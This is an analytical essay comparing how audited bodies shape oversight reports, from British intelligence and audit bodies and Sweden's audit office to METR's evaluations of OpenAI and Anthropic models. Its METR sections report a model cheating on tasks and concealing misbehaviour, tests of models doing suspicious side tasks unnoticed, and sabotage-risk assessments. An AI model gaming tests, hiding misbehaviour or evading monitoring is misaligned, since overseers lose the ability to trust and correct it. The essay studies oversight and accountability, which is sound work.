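The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes the report as "delayed seemingly over the conclusions" rather than to protect secrets. Johnson's motive remains unproven, since a busy Prime Minister might not find time to review a 50-page report in 19 days. But after the election, the government said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that he had approved the report and was content that publication would not harm national security, a view the agencies had reached before the election.

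Brazil's audit lottery suggests that findings can matter more when voters see them before they vote, though nobody measured what effect the Russia report would have had in Britain. It is unclear whether the delay helped the government. Emily Thornberry, Labour's foreign affairs spokesperson, listed alleged links between Russia and Johnson's party and advisers, and challenged ministers to disprove them by publishing the report. David Davis, a Conservative, said that holding it back had left a vacuum for "paranoid fantasies". Pincher assured members that there was no evidence of successful Russian interference in British elections, a claim they could not check against the unpublished report.

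Publication then had to wait for a new committee, which presented the report on 21 July 2020, more than seven months after the election. The government later said that the report belonged to the committee. But the Prime Minister nominates the committee's members, after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, before Parliament appoints them, so the government had some influence over this second delay too.

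Elections had interrupted the committee's work before. The government was still reviewing a report on guidance for officers involved in interrogating detainees when the 2010 election came, and the report was never published, according to Democratic Audit's *The government's handling of the Intelligence and Security Committee's detainee reports* (2018). A later report on British involvement in lethal drone strikes came back with suggested redactions after four months, only days before the Prime Minister called the 2017 election.

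Parliament has kept the ten-day limit as a convention. In March 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Iran to a different Prime Minister and asked for a reply by 6 April. According to the committee, the report came out on 10 July, 15 weeks after the committee sent it. There was no election in that period, but the committee's own preparations may have taken some of the time.

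The American committee had more leverage because the dispute was about content. President Obama publicly supported releasing the summary, so Feinstein could refuse to publish a version with too much removed and press for better terms. Grieve had no disputed passages to bargain over, and refusing to publish would have added to the delay. He needed a reply by a fixed date and had no legal power to compel one.

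### Who controls the British committee's staff and budget

The Cabinet Office helps to clear the committee's reports and controls the committee's staff and money, while the committee oversees substantial parts of the Cabinet Office. In a public notice in May 2025, the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, warned of an "oversight crisis" and accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*.

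According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (December 2025), the committee's office had the equivalent of 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million after the 2013 Act. The Cabinet Office cut these to 9 posts and £1.425 million for 2024/25, although the bodies the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Members, whose press officer still had a Cabinet Office email address, said that problems with resources, governance and remit had together left them unable at times to carry out their legal duties.

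The notice contained no claim that the Cabinet Office had used this control to change a finding. But a committee short of staff will probably complete fewer inquiries, and it has less capacity to challenge the redactions agencies propose.

Relations improved after July 2025, when the committee met the Prime Minister for the first time in over ten years. He promised to explore all options for securing its independence. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that his department had agreed to the committee's request for more money and staff. Officials were still working with members on a new way of running the office, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

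In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded documents about the appointment of Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The government had to refer any redactions for national security or international relations to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which gave the committee an unusual power to review cuts to the government's own papers. The committee met senior Cabinet Office officials about the demand on 26 February and then issued a public statement recording what had happened (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). The committee reviews the government's proposed cuts to these papers, whereas the Prime Minister makes the final decision on security when the committee wants to publish a report of its own.

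In May the committee announced its decisions on 337 documents and complained that the government was making other redactions, such as those of personal data and junior officials' names, "far too broadly". Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files 'too broad', says watchdog* that the committee also accused ministers of withholding papers, including Mandelson's security vetting file, without authority. The committee held that ministers needed Parliament's permission to make cuts on grounds such as privacy, though junior officials have a reasonable claim to it.

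The Cabinet Office still decides which documents the committee sees for this purpose. Little (2026), the department's most senior official, wrote to Beamish on 5 November that police had cleared more papers for release. Her officials would assess which might need security redactions and refer those to the committee. She expected to finish preparing the papers before Parliament's Christmas break.

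## Showing the draft to the audited party: Britain and Sweden

The intelligence committees in Washington and London could at least see which words a government wanted to cut. Whenever auditors send out a draft, they give the audited party a chance to get the wording softened, which leaves no such record. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines central government spending for Parliament, not only invites comments but also tries to get the audited department to agree the facts before publication.

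### Agreeing the facts at the UK National Audit Office

The department's accounting officer agrees them. This is usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. Under HM Treasury's guidance for officials who deal with the auditors, *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), a team usually led by the finance director follows an NAO study from the start and asks about the emerging findings. If a serious dispute remains before the auditors start writing, the accounting officer can take it to the head of the NAO, though this rarely happens.

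By convention, the auditors then show one draft to the department's finance director and another to its accounting officer, as the National Audit Office (2024) explained when it refused a request to release them. If the accounting officer is satisfied, they confirm this in writing. The department usually gets an embargoed copy of the report at least two days before publication. By then, the auditors want comments only on the draft press notice.

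The head of the NAO decides the final text. If the accounting officer still disputes a fact, the department should ask the auditors to print the disagreement, with reasons, beside the disputed statement. HM Treasury says the two sides very rarely fail to agree.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee bases many of its hearings on NAO reports and questions accounting officers in public. Agreeing the facts beforehand helps the committee, because officials who have already accepted the figures cannot easily spend the hearing disputing them, and members can ask why a project went wrong. The NAO gives much the same reason for clearing its reports with departments.

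This also gives the department some leverage. It cannot veto a report, but it can decline to agree one, and auditors who know that the committee dislikes disputed facts have a reason to settle. The accounting officer does too, since the committee may ask about the disagreement in public. Printed disagreements are so rare either because the auditors usually get the facts right or because one side usually gives way, and the number of disagreements is consistent with both explanations.

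### What a department can negotiate

The NAO describes the two drafts as a check on factual accuracy, but the Treasury tells officials to seek agreement on "completeness and balance" as well. It also tells them to object to omissions that create an unfair impression and to recommendations they consider impractical. If they cannot negotiate reasonable changes, the Treasury says the accounting officer should take the matter to the head of the NAO.

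Disputes over facts are the easiest to settle. If the draft puts a project 14 months behind schedule and the department says 11, the two sides should be able to settle it from the project's records. Disputes over completeness are harder. A department may ask the auditors to add that a supplier went bankrupt, which is true and fair to mention, but enough true excuses can obscure a criticism. Disputes over balance concern emphasis and wording, such as whether officials "failed to" do something or "did not fully" do it, and no document can settle them.

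Only the head of the NAO decides the conclusion on value for money. But that conclusion depends on the facts and emphasis earlier in the report, so a department can weaken the support for it by getting those changed, even if the conclusion itself stays the same.

The NAO also publishes faster investigations, which set out facts without passing judgement. The Treasury says these facts should "speak for themselves". The message then depends entirely on which facts are included and in what order, so a department that negotiates over these choices is negotiating over nearly everything in the report.

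### Telling a correction from a softened finding

Showing the draft to the people it criticises gives them a fair hearing and can also strengthen the report. One wrong figure can give officials grounds to dismiss the whole report, and a criticism is more convincing once the people it concerns have tried to rebut it and failed. The NAO adds that departments and outside bodies share information more freely when they can talk to auditors in confidence. Without that confidentiality, it would have to rely more on its legal powers of access, which would take longer and cost more.

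Good relations may also help the findings have an effect. Carrington, in *Riksrevisionen as an Agent of Change in Swedish Public Administration*, found that Swedish agencies were more inclined to change the more they saw the national auditors as consultants. Agencies that saw the relationship as one of accountability were also more inclined to change, so auditors need not give up criticism to be useful.

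These benefits come from comments that improve the report. One way to tell such comments from pressure is to check whether officials supplied new evidence for the change. Suppose a draft says a department did not know how many of its flood barriers worked. If officials produce an inspection log covering every barrier, the auditors should delete the sentence. If officials show that they began a survey last month, the auditors should mention the survey and keep the sentence. If officials only call the sentence unbalanced, and the published version says the department "had incomplete information", the auditors have softened the finding.

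The test needs one exception. Officials sometimes show that the auditors misread evidence they already had, for instance by counting barriers awaiting a routine service as broken. That is a good reason to change the draft, even without a new document, as long as another person could check the officials' reason against the evidence.

New evidence from a department can also justify a smaller change to the report than the department asks for. The Treasury tells departments to act at once when an audit clearly exposes poor performance, without waiting for the report. Such prompt action is one of the best results of showing officials the findings early. If a department proves that it has repaired a barrier that was broken for three years, the report should include the repair but keep the finding that the barrier was broken.

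Comparing drafts with the published report cannot detect softening that happens before the first draft, because there is no harsher sentence to compare. To assess later changes, a reviewer needs the original sentence, the comment on it, any evidence submitted with the comment, and the final wording. Even a short public list helps, such as METR's record of issues it dropped after correspondence.

### Evidence on what happens to drafts

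The National Audit Office (NAO) does not always keep a full record of the changes its teams make while clearing reports with audited bodies. Each year independent reviewers check a sample of its published reports, including how well the conclusions match the evidence. In 2025 they examined 12 reports and found that ten met the office's standards, but they occasionally wanted more detailed records of these changes, according to the NAO's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026). The NAO did not say how many reports this affected.

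Audit teams also described heavy pressure in the final stages of a report, including tight clearance timetables and late changes. This pressure leaves them less time to argue over wording and to record the reasons for changing it, though their accounts do not prove that anyone gave in to a department.

Most of the 39 survey responses from audited bodies, covering 28 NAO reports, expressed high satisfaction with how the auditors had dealt with comments on factual accuracy. In a separate survey, only 59 per cent of officials agreed that the NAO's value-for-money studies focused on the right issues, so the satisfaction was not simply politeness. But a department would be as satisfied if the auditors had dropped a valid criticism as if they had corrected a real error.

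A Swedish survey has the same weakness. In *Riksrevisionens effektivitetsgranskningar*, Bringselius (2016) asked people with a stake in the country's performance audits what they thought of them. Of those who answered, 81 per cent found the dialogue open and 84 per cent saw the auditors as objective and independent. These opinions about the process provide little evidence about particular sentences.

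For a thesis published in 1999, the Swedish political scientist Shirin Ahlbäck closely studied four performance audits to see whether politicians or the audited body had interfered improperly. Sweden then had two state audit bodies, one led by politicians appointed by parliament and the other a government agency. According to *Översyn av Riksrevisionen*, a 2016 report by the Swedish parliament's constitution committee, Ahlbäck found that the body led by politicians worked independently, while the government agency had compromised its integrity towards the government and, in one case, towards the body it was auditing.

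Four audits are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Ahlbäck also found that parliament had consistently taken little interest in the politicians' audits. The politicians may have found it easier to stay independent if little depended on their findings.

A more direct method would be to compare drafts with published reports and look for the evidence behind each change. Outsiders cannot do this with drafts from the National Audit Office (NAO). In 2024 it refused a request for drafts of a report on government compensation schemes that it had already published. The NAO argued that drafts may contain errors and do not represent its head's conclusions, and that releasing them would draw attention away from the final report. It also feared that its head could be sued over released drafts, because the legal protection for reports to Parliament might not cover them.

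The concern about distraction is strongest just before a committee hearing and much weaker several years later, but the concern about frank discussion lasts longer because officials who expect publication at any date may write more guardedly. The NAO could address both concerns by letting an independent reviewer compare drafts in confidence and publish only the number and type of unexplained changes. Its reviewers already see some of the necessary files.

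Departments used to mark papers about how they handled an audit "Not for NAO Eyes". The government dropped the label in 1997, and auditors may now ask for such papers, including those marked before then.

### Maxwellisation and the HBOS report

The NAO mostly negotiates with institutions. People criticised by name in a public report have more to lose than a department does, and they often have lawyers. British practice is to show them the criticism before publication and consider their replies. This is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over criticisms of him in a public report, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Committee review of Maxwellisation*.

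The bank HBOS failed in 2008, and two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), wrote the report on what went wrong. In July 2015 Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee how much work the replies to the draft had involved. By then 35 people and their lawyers had made 1,425 representations, about 41 per person, according to Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics*.

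A member of the review team analysed each representation, and the more contentious points went to a steering group of senior people from both regulators. This was slow, but a later reviewer would need a file linking each objection to a decision to distinguish corrections from softened findings. The number of representations does not show how many led to changes, or how many of those changes were supported by evidence.

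Maxwellisation took about 14 months, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee commissions Maxwellisation*. The regulators published their report in December 2015, seven years after the bank failed, so Maxwellisation accounts for only about a sixth of the wait.

The number of objections an author expects may also affect the first draft. Expecting 41 from each person criticised gives the author a reason to criticise fewer people or to choose wording that lawyers won't contest. This might make the report fairer, but it might equally remove criticism that the evidence supports. Well-paid executives can afford to have lawyers raise more objections than junior staff can, so the pressure is likely to be greatest when the report concerns the most senior people.

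In March 2016 the Treasury Committee commissioned the barrister Andrew Green QC to set out what the law requires and what problems the practice causes, and to recommend a fair and proportionate process for future financial inquiries. The committee had heard evidence that the HBOS process was unnecessarily long and knew of similar complaints about the official inquiry into the Iraq war, according to its *Maxwellisation inquiry*.

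Authors who are unsure how much the law demands will tend to delay their reports by offering extra rounds of comment, because a lawsuit would be worse for them than a few months' wait. Green's review came out in November 2016. Members of the committee questioned him and his co-author, Fraser Campbell, about it in May 2018 (House of Commons, 2018).

### Sweden's audit office in 2016

Maxwellisation at least sends objections through a known channel. A scandal at Sweden's national audit office raised the question of contacts outside any such channel. Three auditors general led the office, and each decided alone on the conclusions of their own audits. Each could also decide whether a completed audit should lead to a report at all, as one of them, Margareta Åberg, told parliament's constitution committee.

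In the summer of 2016, the newspaper Dagens Nyheter published a series of articles about the office. It reported that Åberg and her colleague Ulf Bengtsson seemed to have sidestepped the strict rules that bind the office because it audits public bodies, according to The Local's *Sweden's state watchdog rocked by cronyism claim* (2016). The articles also described suspected conflicts of interest and cronyism, and much of the coverage concerned recruitment.

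Susanne Ackum, the third auditor general, announced her resignation on 8 July. Bengtsson asked to leave on 31 August. Åberg followed on 15 September but stayed until a successor could take over.

At a hearing on 5 August, Åberg defended the hiring. The office had filled 26 posts for managers and subject experts in performance audit. Five of the recruits came straight from the finance ministry, and 12 had worked there at some point. Åberg said that the office needed people who understood how government worked, that none of the recruits had held political posts at the ministry, and that the office checked for conflicts of interest before every audit. Such checks can stop people from auditing their own past decisions, but they do less about any reluctance to embarrass former colleagues, which could soften a finding even if nobody asked for that.

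Åberg also had to explain why the office had abandoned some audits. She had stopped one on unaccompanied refugee children, although a good draft existed, because it covered the period before autumn 2015 and she considered it no longer meaningful to publish. She said the office would return to the subject. Her reason may well have been sound, but it concerned the audit's relevance, and nobody had shown that the draft was wrong. The public did not get to read the auditors' findings.

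In July Åberg had commissioned Hans-Gunnar Axberger, a professor of constitutional law, to investigate, so she chose the person who would examine changes she had helped to lead. But Axberger presented his report to the constitution committee himself in October. His task included examining both the formal audit process and contacts with outsiders. He also assessed the abandoned audits and an audit of the Skåne county administrative board, a state agency in southern Sweden. Bengtsson had faced questions about his involvement in that audit.

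Konstitutionsutskottet summarised Axberger's general criticisms of the office. He said it had an informal culture in which its leaders put their own judgement and internal custom ahead of legal rules. He also said it needed outside supervision and should keep its distance from those it audits, partly by not recruiting directly from the government's offices. Six of the eight auditors general elected for full terms had left early, which he took as a sign that the post was badly designed.

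These findings concern risk, and the committee's summary did not report that an audited body had changed a particular conclusion. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders softened reports. It is better evidence that a constitutional guarantee of independence does not control what an auditor general discusses with outsiders or whom he or she hires.

In November 2016, the committee called for a cross-party review to consider, among other things, whether the conflict-of-interest rules were sufficient, how to supervise the auditors, and when the office must account for audits that have passed the preparatory stage. Requiring the office to account for those audits would make it harder to drop a finished draft unnoticed.

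Parliament filled the posts before the review was complete, electing three new auditors general in February 2017, according to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Öppen utfrågning om Riksrevisionen* (2017). The review, chaired by the president of the Supreme Administrative Court, published its final report the following year as 2017 års riksrevisionsutredning's *Översyn av Riksrevisionen* (2018).

The review favoured a single auditor general with two deputies, but left the decision to a further inquiry. It also proposed letting parliament appoint an acting auditor general and impose a waiting period on those who leave the post. Stockholm University replied that it was unclear how these proposals related to the problems of 2016, such as how much freedom the auditors general should have over recruitment. A waiting period may discourage auditors from going easy on a future employer, but it does not address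 the loyalties that new recruits bring.

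## What OpenAI and Anthropic could remove from METR's reports

Britain's National Audit Office can use legal powers to obtain records that a department will not share. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has no such powers and works on terms that developers set. It ran its first tests, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the two companies. It later said that nobody should consider the work an audit.

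Both companies have since let METR publish detailed reports, some of them critical. But both kept the power to remove material from them, and in November 2026 Anthropic removed material on a large scale.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's posts

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

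METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI, which would check the post for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge conclusions about safety or risk. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made any other change it considered problematic. It was free to publish anything based only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

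This legal right could have affected the central findings. The model cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR did not trust its own measurement. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly from benchmark scores provided by OpenAI. It also judged OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous behaviour partly from internal incidents that OpenAI had described. If any of this information was still non-public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusions METR drew from it.

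The published post suggests that OpenAI used its power sparingly. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. A company determined to protect its product would have tried to remove those sentences. But METR could vouch only for changes made because of the review, and its staff knew while writing that OpenAI's communications team would read the text. Such a team's usual job is to protect the company's reputation, and lawyers and engineers can check for trade secrets without it.

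METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 was subject to similar constraints. METR disclosed the non-disclosure agreement and the legal review in the report itself, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in an online comment:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm;
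- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication.

Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but the cuts made the conclusions harder to check. The wording of a checklist matters because a company can truthfully confirm a narrow assumption while a broader one is false. Longer extracts would have let readers judge whether METR had understood the model's reasoning.

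### The contract terms OpenAI published

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The understanding METR described was narrower, covering only confidentiality and intellectual property. Checking for accuracy can improve a report, but it also lets the audited party argue about emphasis, as the British audits showed.

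OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts that it called illustrative, so METR's terms may differ. In one excerpt, an evaluator may publish non-commercial research if it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no acceptable reasons for refusing.

The definition of confidential information gives OpenAI even more control. It includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the public, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using one. If an evaluator discovers that an early version of a model lies to its testers, and OpenAI retrains the model before release, the evaluator still needs OpenAI's permission to report the finding, because the version that lied was never released. The same would apply to a model that OpenAI used only inside the company.

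Another excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. METR published its evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 11 months apart, so a finding held back for two years would probably concern a model that OpenAI had already replaced. A further clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's consent to tell readers which restrictions it had accepted.

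Other evaluators work under the same kind of review. OpenAI named two reports that were published after it had checked them for confidentiality and accuracy: Apollo Research's on the model o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. An evaluator that relies on repeat business still has a reason to avoid disputes over wording.

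Anthropic also had some control over what Apollo could share. When METR was reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it received permission to talk with Apollo about what Apollo saw when it tested an early version of the model. If evaluators need permission to share findings with each other, a developer can prevent one from learning that another has found the same problem.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

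Anthropic wrote a report about its own models and had METR review it. Anthropic gave METR the full text, marked the passages it planned to remove from the public version, and asked METR to comment publicly on those cuts. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee similarly reviewed the government's redactions to the Mandelson papers, but it made decisions about the documents, whereas METR could only give an opinion.

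The first report reviewed in this way covered "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed the redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kinds of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
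- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report's claims.

The fourth criterion covers only METR's disagreements. A redacted passage could be irrelevant to those and still matter to a reader who doubts a claim that METR accepts.

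Anthropic made fairly small cuts, mostly to technical details about training and how its models differed. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that there were no unmarked cuts.

Some of the cuts were nevertheless material. Anthropic had removed its estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to judge how capable the two models were. It agreed that Anthropic should keep the details private but recommended a summary, and Anthropic then told readers what kind of information it had given METR. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so the public, in relying on METR's review, was also relying on Anthropic for this figure.

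In early 2026, Anthropic asked METR about five redactions for Claude Opus 4.6. It justified four as protecting intellectual property. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted those labels, though it noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention "operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

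This is more than readers of the Hawkei audit learned about its cuts. But METR assessed only the marked passages. Anthropic had also told METR things privately that were never in the risk report, and METR did not review whether each of them should have been included. A developer could therefore get a favorable assessment of its redactions by leaving awkward facts out of the draft.

### Criticisms that METR dropped

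METR also shows developers its criticisms before publication, and they can then revise their own reports. In the 2025 pilot, an earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR gave these totals in a footnote and said that Anthropic had addressed many of its points, but it did not list the issues that no longer appeared.

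METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. The first covered the version Anthropic shared on 11 February 2026, and the second covered a revision shared on 3 March. METR recommended the first to readers because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. An appendix to METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists the changes. METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that had already been resolved in private correspondence. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the company's current training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals.

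Even the first review did not record everything METR had initially objected to, because the two sides corresponded while METR wrote it. METR handled this by labelling three criticisms as resolved by private correspondence and saying that it had made another less severe.

One of the downgraded criticisms concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. If some tasks reward a model for gaining power, the model may learn to seek it. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for such incentives, but METR considered the information in the risk report inadequate and rated this a significant issue. Anthropic then privately shared more about the results, further scans and a staff review, and METR lowered the issue to minor. METR told readers that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the training environments, and that a basic manual check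 had not found these more worrying than the rest.

This counts as a correction rather than a softened finding, because Anthropic supplied new evidence and METR kept the criticism that the evidence did not answer. The public can follow the reasoning without seeing the scan. That is not possible in another case, where METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic gave METR "some information about the cause", and METR dropped the criticism without telling readers what the cause was.

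Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always help the company. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR published this, and became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. During the pilot, Anthropic first said that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

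### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR published a second pair of reviews, which covered a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field during months of use.

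METR judged the conclusion and the argument separately, which made it harder for the company to present METR's agreement as an endorsement. A developer that could edit the review might prefer to keep only the agreement.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five had initially given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to discuss those answers. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers. While METR was working on the May review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

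METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original May review. It removed the issue from the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, because it expected Anthropic to correct the public text. The updated review therefore credited Anthropic with a correction that Anthropic had not yet published. METR promised to update the review again if the final changes differed in ways that affected its opinion, and it again recommended the original review to readers.

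The episode also shows that a single round of questions can miss an error. METR had already sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions for the March review, and had criticised the survey in that review, but still repeated the error.

Both pairs of reviews came out too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6, which had been public for weeks by March. Clearance was not the main reason. METR submitted the March reviews for Anthropic's approval eight days before publishing them, and the final May versions 11 days before. Both waits were far shorter than the Pentagon's average for GAO's drafts, although Anthropic had already seen earlier drafts of both reviews.

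### Anthropic's power to veto the reviews

OpenAI cleared METR's text, and Anthropic also had to clear METR's reviews. METR assessed the cuts Anthropic made to its own text, which makes Anthropic's arrangement look more independent than it was.

| METR's publication | Developer's power over METR's text | What METR reported about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, Aug 2025 | Legal review under a non-disclosure agreement | Three kinds of material redacted |
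| Pilot sabotage review, Oct 2025 | Publication review by Anthropic | No modifications |
| Opus 4.6 reviews, Mar 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| Automated research reviews, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol post, June 2026 | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| AI acceleration assessment, Nov 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

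In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had the formal power to veto an entire review. This was at least as broad as OpenAI's right, which METR described as covering conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said the veto existed because both sides were still piloting the process, and that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

Two other terms made the veto less dangerous. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the risk report, so outsiders could have asked why if no review had appeared. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. By contrast, when a government fails to table an audit, legislators may not know that a finished report exists.

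The one change METR reported in March was rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how much Anthropic had altered its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information, but it did not publish the earlier wording. On the same subject, METR wrote in the first of its two March reviews that the changes between the models "are significant enough" to weaken any reassurance drawn from Opus 4.5's behaviour, and in the second that they are "plausibly significant enough". METR said that it had updated some passages where Anthropic's revisions partly resolved a disagreement, which may explain the added "plausibly", but readers cannot confirm this without knowing what Anthropic revised.

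### METR's own rules

METR has tried to reduce its dependence on the companies it examines. It accepts no payment from them, though it uses free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers. It has also committed to disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove, according to its website. It can afford to refuse the money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* page for August 2026. But METR still needs access to a company's internal records, which money cannot replace and the company can withhold.

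METR can avoid clearance by testing models after their release, without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator working independently can publish what it likes, but it cannot see unreleased models, internal incidents or how a company uses AI in its own research.

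METR also limits what its own staff may say. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, employees must base their comments about developers only on public information, and they should leave sweeping comparisons between companies to METR's official statements. The policy protects the trust on which METR's access depends, but it also bars an employee who considers a redaction misleading from using the hidden evidence to correct the public's impression.

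In October 2026 METR published its approach to transparency in risk assessments. Under this approach, in an assessment of Anthropic that was already under way, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. These rights did not let METR restore redacted passages, but they prevented the kind of concealed redaction that, according to Senator Rockefeller, the White House had wanted in the CIA detention study.

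### The redacted assessment of November 2026

Anthropic used its power to remove material far more heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can learn to control them.

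Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access in return for the right to redact any non-public information. METR saw internal measures of training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and staff surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld relevant information from METR because it judged the information too sensitive to share.

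METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI use probably explained most of the acceleration, and it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles, so readers could not check this last finding, which is among the most alarming in the assessment.

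The result resembles the Indian audit of the Rafale purchase, in which the auditors published their conclusion about the price but not the prices. METR disclosed more about what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and other descriptions in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers, who could not see it, might have interpreted it differently.

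Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

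This argument is serious, because if a particular research method had doubled Anthropic's speed, an audit that described it could help every competitor do the same. But the argument grows stronger as the finding becomes more worrying, so it would justify the most secrecy when the public most needed to check the evidence. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month and its rivals would have valued the same details. In its Opus 4.6 reviews, METR had separated intellectual property from public safety passage by passage. Doing the same here would be more useful, because far more was missing.

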